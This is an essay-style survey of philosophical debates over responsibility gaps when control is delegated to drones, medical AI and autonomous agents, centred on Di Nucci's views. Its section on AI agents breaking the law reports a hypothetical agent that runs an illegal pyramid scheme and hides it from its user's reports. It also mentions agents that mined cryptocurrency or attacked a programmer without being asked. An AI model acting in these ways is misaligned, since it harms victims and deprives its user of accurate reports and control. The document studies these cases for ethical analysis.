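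Di Nucci's own objection to how states use drones concerns people who are in control. He argues that drones make it more acceptable for governments to carry out targeted killings. In *Are drones out of control?* he supports this with a May 2013 speech in which President Obama warned that manned operations would make Americans look like an occupying army and might set off an international crisis. Drones let the government do things that would otherwise have been too damaging politically.

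Di Nucci develops the point a year later against the journalist Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. They assume that drones make war more likely by sparing the attacker's soldiers, and they argue that this can be good. Fear of casualties helped to keep the Clinton administration out of Rwanda, so drones might lead to more humanitarian interventions. Di Nucci does not deny this possibility, but he asks whether the good interventions would make up for all the other violence that drones make easier.

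Di Nucci also doubts that saving soldiers is the main reason for using drones. Drone strikes are harder for the media to report on, they escape some of the procedures and laws that apply to other operations, and foreign governments may find them easier to accept. If these are the real reasons, drones could make war more likely even while increasing deaths on the attacker's side, for example because enemies who can no longer reach soldiers turn to terrorism against civilians. He offers no evidence that this happens and says only that the arguments he examines cannot rule it out.

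None of this excuses the leaders who order the strikes. If anything, it is a reason to watch them more closely, because the features that make drones politically convenient also make it harder for the public to learn what its government has done.

### Advice and decisions in medicine

Di Nucci returned to delegation in a 2019 exchange about medical AI. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall had argued that systems like IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, might disregard individual patients' values and wishes. Di Nucci replied that she had confused machine learning with AI in general and had overlooked what large amounts of data could do for personalized medicine. His main objection was that she had failed to distinguish giving evidence-based advice from making a decision. A hospital can delegate the advice to a machine without delegating the decision. In *No we shouldn’t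 be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) answered that her argument was not "technoapocalyptic" and that such systems create both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

The two disagree less than they seem to in their exchange. Di Nucci also sees risks, as he explains in the DataEthics interview *Bioethics Professor*. He wants machine learning to be used first, when it can search through possible diagnoses and treatments without missing anything, and a doctor to evaluate what it finds. He thinks Watson could take patients' values into account better than overworked oncologists can. But he worries that its advice would then be opaque and no longer purely medical, so doctors and patients could not responsibly base a decision on it.

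When software only gives advice, a human still makes a choice close to any harm, which makes responsibility easier to trace. But this helps only if the doctor can judge the advice. Di Nucci fears that poor countries will buy expensive software, close training programs for young doctors to pay for it, and lose the ability to evaluate what it suggests. A doctor in such a hospital would still sign for the treatment, but she might be unable to foresee that it was wrong. In that case, blaming the officials who closed the programs would be fairer than blaming her, if they could have foreseen the consequences.

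The last chapter of Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* is called "Delegating Responsibility?", and he also published a chapter with Thomas Grote, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Control* (2020). In the interview, given before the book came out, he says that we "can delegate some control but should not delegate responsibility," because machines are not responsible. That reason agrees with premise 3, that the autonomous system cannot be responsible. His view is that people should remain answerable for what they delegate, but this doesn't show that someone is culpable whenever a machine does harm.

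In the interview, Di Nucci also sets a much stricter limit on delegation than in his earlier work. He tells DataEthics that we must be able to reconstruct and explain every step of an algorithm, or we lose meaningful human control. Such control requires a system to respond to human reasons and a person to be able to answer for it. The neural networks that Matthias described would fail Di Nucci's test, since nobody can read what they have learned. Taken literally, the test would require society to give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic.

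## Objections to Di Nucci's view and rival answers

In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision to a machine lose none of their responsibility for the outcome. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports the argument and adapts one of its examples. A hospital's managers let a machine decide how to divide money among treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that. The manufacturer may share the responsibility if the software was faulty, but the managers still chose to delegate the decision.

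This goes further than Di Nucci's claim about control, because it is directly about responsibility. But the comparison leaves out that the two cases can differ in what the managers could foresee. Managers who draw up a budget know what is in it, but if a machine draws it up, they may not find out that it has cut the money for dialysis until clinics start turning patients away.

### When an AI agent breaks the law

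The problem is harder with AI agents, which choose their own means to a goal. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money." The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through the freelance platform Fiverr to establish a company and organize meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running, and the agent has invented a fringe religion to inspire followers. The user never meant to commit a crime and is shocked.

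Krook, who is writing about criminal law rather than Di Nucci, finds that possibly nobody is guilty in the pyramid scheme. The user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and software cannot have a guilty mind. The hired workers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of. English law calls a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an "innocent agent." In one case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. In the pyramid scheme, no person used the innocent workers the way the husband used his wife.

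The user may still be morally culpable. Di Nucci has not discussed this case, but he could point out that the user had weeks to check what the agent was doing and stop it. Unlike the political leader whose drones nobody could call back, the user had overall control and neglected to use it. The user could also have foreseen the kind of harm, if not the details. Krook mentions an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked, and another agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Someone who knows of such incidents and still gives an agent a payment card and an open-ended goal risks other people's money.

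Suppose instead that the user forbids anything illegal, sets a low spending limit and reads the agent's reports every evening, but the agent leaves the pyramid scheme out of them. It is hard to say what more the user should have done. If the developer tested the agent carefully and never saw it conceal anything, there is a responsibility gap. Comparing the user with someone who acts alone doesn't close the gap, because a person who set up a pyramid scheme without an agent would know about it.

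Krook proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so that courts could convict them without proof of intent or carelessness. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. This would close the legal gap. But a user who ignores a well-known risk is usually at fault anyway, so strict liability would make the most difference to careful users, whom it is least fair to punish.

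Making people pay compensation is easier to justify than blaming them. One could divide the cost according to how much control each party had before the harm and how much each expected to gain. The user chose the goal and hoped to profit, while the developer built the safeguards and sold the service, so both would owe the victims something. But expecting to benefit from a machine does not make anyone culpable for what it does.

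### Human delegates can answer for themselves

Di Nucci holds that delegating control works the same way whether one delegates to a person or to a system, but responsibility seems to work differently in the two cases. If a shop owner carefully chooses an accountant who then steals from customers, the accountant is to blame even if the owner is not. If the owner chooses accounting software just as carefully and it takes the customers' money, there may be nobody to blame.

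Di Nucci holds that the owner's responsibility does not depend on whether anyone else is also responsible. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) does not discuss Di Nucci but supports this point by citing the philosopher Zimmerman, who denies that people divide responsibility like a pie. An owner who chose carelessly is therefore fully responsible whether or not the delegate is human. But if the owner was careful, there is someone to blame only if the delegate is human.

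In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) uses delegation to identify people who are responsible even in such cases. She credits the idea that delegation can explain our relations with technology to Di Nucci's book and his 2014 paper with Santoni de Sio. She distinguishes whether a harm is attributable to a person, so that it makes sense to judge that person morally for it, from whether the person is also blameworthy.

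Porter attributes a harm to the people who delegated the task because they set the task in motion, the machine took a human's place in carrying it out, and they authorized the machine to do so. Setting something in motion is not enough, since someone who starts a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. But when the delegators have also authorized the machine to act, the harm counts as if they had done it themselves, even if they could neither foresee nor prevent it. Porter therefore rejects premise 1, that responsibility requires control, more completely than Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio did when they traced responsibility to an outcome the person could have expected.

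In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses robots that adapt to each resident's preferences when helping them stand up. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists for no discernible reason. On her account, the injury is attributable to the manager who put the robot to work and to the people who designed and approved it. They are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose did not justify exposing residents to that risk.

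Porter describes this as a strict standard, but the care home might meet it. The robots spare the staff exhausting work and help the residents, who are also the people at risk. If the designers tested the robots properly, someone must justify the decision to Tom, but nobody is culpable for his injury.

Authorization is also harder to establish when a machine goes beyond its instructions. The user in Krook's example authorized the agent to make money, not to defraud people. If a human employee committed fraud after being given the same instruction, she would have exceeded her authority, and we would blame her. Di Nucci could reply that people who delegate to something that cannot answer for its actions thereby agree to answer for them. He has not put it this way, but the reply fits his view that we should not delegate responsibility to machines. It gives us a good reason to make delegators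 explain what happened and perhaps pay for the damage, but not to blame them if they took every reasonable precaution.

### Four gaps instead of one

Answering for a harm differs from being culpable for it, and a machine can make either difficult. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore divide the responsibility gap into four. They call forward-looking responsibility "active responsibility".

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
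|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for a harm | A car crash that nobody involved could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A welfare agency whose contractor won't disclose why its system failed |
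| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | A manager who thinks her product's effect on users' privacy is not her concern |

Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. A large bureaucracy can create them too, because each official contributes a little to a decision that nobody made alone.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Di Nucci only for the collection on drones, but their list of responsibility gaps helps show how far his argument extends. It applies to the culpability gap when someone could have foreseen the harm, but it does less to address moral accountability. The members of a department can explain why they installed automatic lights, but a doctor who explains why she uses diagnostic software has not explained the diagnosis. Di Nucci's demand that people be able to reconstruct every step of an algorithm would prevent this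 gap by ruling out such software, but it doesn't show how to close the gap when the software is used.

Di Nucci's example of the lights is more useful for public accountability. Department members control the lights only if they have a say in whether to install them. Likewise, an agency that cannot inspect or replace its contractor's system has lost control of it. On active responsibility, Di Nucci gives reasons why delegators ought to keep answering for what they delegate, but whether a manager knows or cares about those reasons depends on her training and incentives.

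Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticize writers who dismiss the problem, mainly in a paper by Simpson and Müller. Simpson and Müller accept that some accidents will be nobody's fault, provided that engineers have made the risk as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for machines whose behavior is so hard to predict, and that engineers shouldn't settle the question alone. Courts once relied on doctors' opinions to decide whether a doctor had been negligent, but have moved away from this because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative.

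Di Nucci does not dismiss the problem in this way, since he wants people to remain responsible. But the objection still matters for his view, because his account of delegation lacks the standard of care needed to judge whether a leader *should* have foreseen that her drones would mistake a bus for a truck.

The remedy that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favor is meaningful human control, a design standard that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. It applies to a machine together with the people and organizations around it, and it has two conditions:

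- **Tracking:** the whole system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, and is aware of and able to fulfil her role as someone who may have to answer for it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the standard to an accident in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The legal process focused on the operator in the car, who could have intervened. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the authorities were both, at first sight, partly culpable and owed the victim's relatives an explanation. This fits well with Di Nucci's idea that people can control a practice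 without steering anything.

Meaningful human control differs in that a system can fail to have it. A self-driving car in a dedicated lane with readable signs might meet the standard without a supervisor, while a system that reprograms itself might not. The standard also does not require people to understand every step of an algorithm. A commander who deploys a weapon she knows is unpredictable can be culpable because of that knowledge. On this point, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are closer to the 2014 paper than Di Nucci was in his later interview.

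### Control gaps and too many responsible people

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, yet it is impossible to blame any human. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible, so blame can't be both fitting and impossible. They don't discuss Di Nucci, but like him they think that people can be to blame indirectly, through earlier choices.

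The argument works against gaps defined this way, but Matthias needs only a case in which a machine causes harm and blaming anyone would be unfair. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that such cases exist but call them accidents.

Their positive proposal, the idea of a *control gap*, is more useful. A machine has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, so that it exposes others to an unacceptable risk. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. Both may hit someone, but only the drunk driver has a control gap. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps in machines, and can be culpable for leaving one open even before anyone gets hurt. They can build in safety barriers, give operators meaningful human control, or restrict where the machine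 operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. In principle, they could also turn the machine into a moral agent.

"Control" here means the machine's control, whereas Di Nucci means the control of the person who delegates. A company might have overall control of its self-driving cars because it can recall them, even though the cars have a control gap because they fail to recognize cyclists. Di Nucci could accept this, since he assumes, in arguing for delegation, that the machine does the task well. But then showing that people keep overall control is not enough to justify using the machine.

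Kiener thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible. He understands responsibility as answerability, and argues that a person must answer for a harm if she helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own, still owes the parents an answer, although "I did my best, but I failed" may be nearly all he can say. It would be disrespectful to treat the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

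In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has designed a self-driving car that speeds up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the sensors sometimes mistake a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tires that grip less well on wet roads. Neither choice alone would have caused an accident, but together they make the car skid and crash. Both people must answer for the crash, and in reality so must testers, regulators and many others. Holding all of them to account is impractical, and picking a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that one of them might volunteer to answer for it, which would let the others hold that person answerable without injustice.

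By this test, the leader whose drone destroyed a bus because of an unforeseeable reflective film must answer to the passengers' families, even though she isn't culpable. This improves on Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's account, which offers little guidance on her case once tracing fails. Kiener also suggests that once people answer for harms in this way, nobody needs to look for someone to blame unless the answers reveal a fault. Sparrow would disagree, because he wants to know whom to put on trial, and he can't learn that from a sincere explanation by someone who did nothing wrong.

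### Should we welcome some gaps?

Danaher, who discusses Di Nucci, thinks it can be good that nobody is responsible. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which any decision sacrifices something important, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. Making such a choice can leave a person with lasting guilt, and others may blame her unfairly. Delegating the choice to another human only moves the burden, as Facebook does when it pays moderators to look at traumatic material. A machine does not suffer, so delegating to it could remove the burden, provided people don't then insist on holding someone responsible.

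Danaher rejects Di Nucci's claim that delegators lose no responsibility, arguing that the decision to delegate is separate from the tragic choice. For example, two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field may be entirely right to ask an arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator decides. He adds that people who recognize how tragic these choices are should be slow to blame anyone for delegating them. He also doubts that the hospital's managers should be responsible for a tragic outcome even if they make the choice themselves.

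The last point is compatible with Di Nucci's view, because managers who would have borne no responsibility for their own decision have none to lose by delegating it. The comparison with an arbitrator is a better objection, but it is persuasive partly because the farmers can ask the arbitrator for reasons. Di Nucci could reply that hospital managers may deserve no blame for a tragic choice and still owe patients an explanation of how they made it. Danaher is less concerned about explanations and thinks an opaque machine may sometimes be preferable because it does not make the sacrifice explicit.

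Di Nucci also wants to relieve people of forward-looking responsibility for tragic choices. Yet he says we should delegate these choices only to reliable machines, and only after open discussion of whether they are really tragic, because companies might otherwise use machines to evade responsibility. Somebody has to keep checking that the machines are reliable, so at least that forward-looking duty remains.

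### Taking responsibility before having control

Van de Poel and Sand begin from Di Nucci's paradox that people must cede control to increase it, and ask who is responsible for the new risks that result. They argue that people can sometimes take on forward-looking responsibility first and acquire the necessary control later. In their example, a woman is upset by dangerous traffic in her neighborhood but has no power to install speed bumps or lower the speed limit. It would be unreasonable for others to make her responsible for road safety, but she can take responsibility for it herself and then organize her neighbors or run for the city council.

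This is reasonable only if she has good grounds to believe she can find a way to make the roads safer and gain enough control to supervise it. Taking on such a responsibility is usually praiseworthy but optional. It may become obligatory if the problem is urgent, or if she is unusually able to solve it or partly to blame for it. Merely having helped to cause the problem is probably not enough, though it can strengthen the other reasons. Van de Poel and Sand also warn that attempts to gain control can create new dangers. Geoengineering, for example, might give people more control over the climate while introducing risks they cannot control.

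Unlike the woman, a company that releases a learning machine knowingly creates the danger and is usually best placed to reduce it. It therefore has a stronger duty to learn how the machine fails and to develop ways of stopping it. Taking on that duty would not make the company culpable for an earlier accident that nobody could have foreseen. Nor would it justify releasing a machine the company has no realistic prospect of bringing under control.
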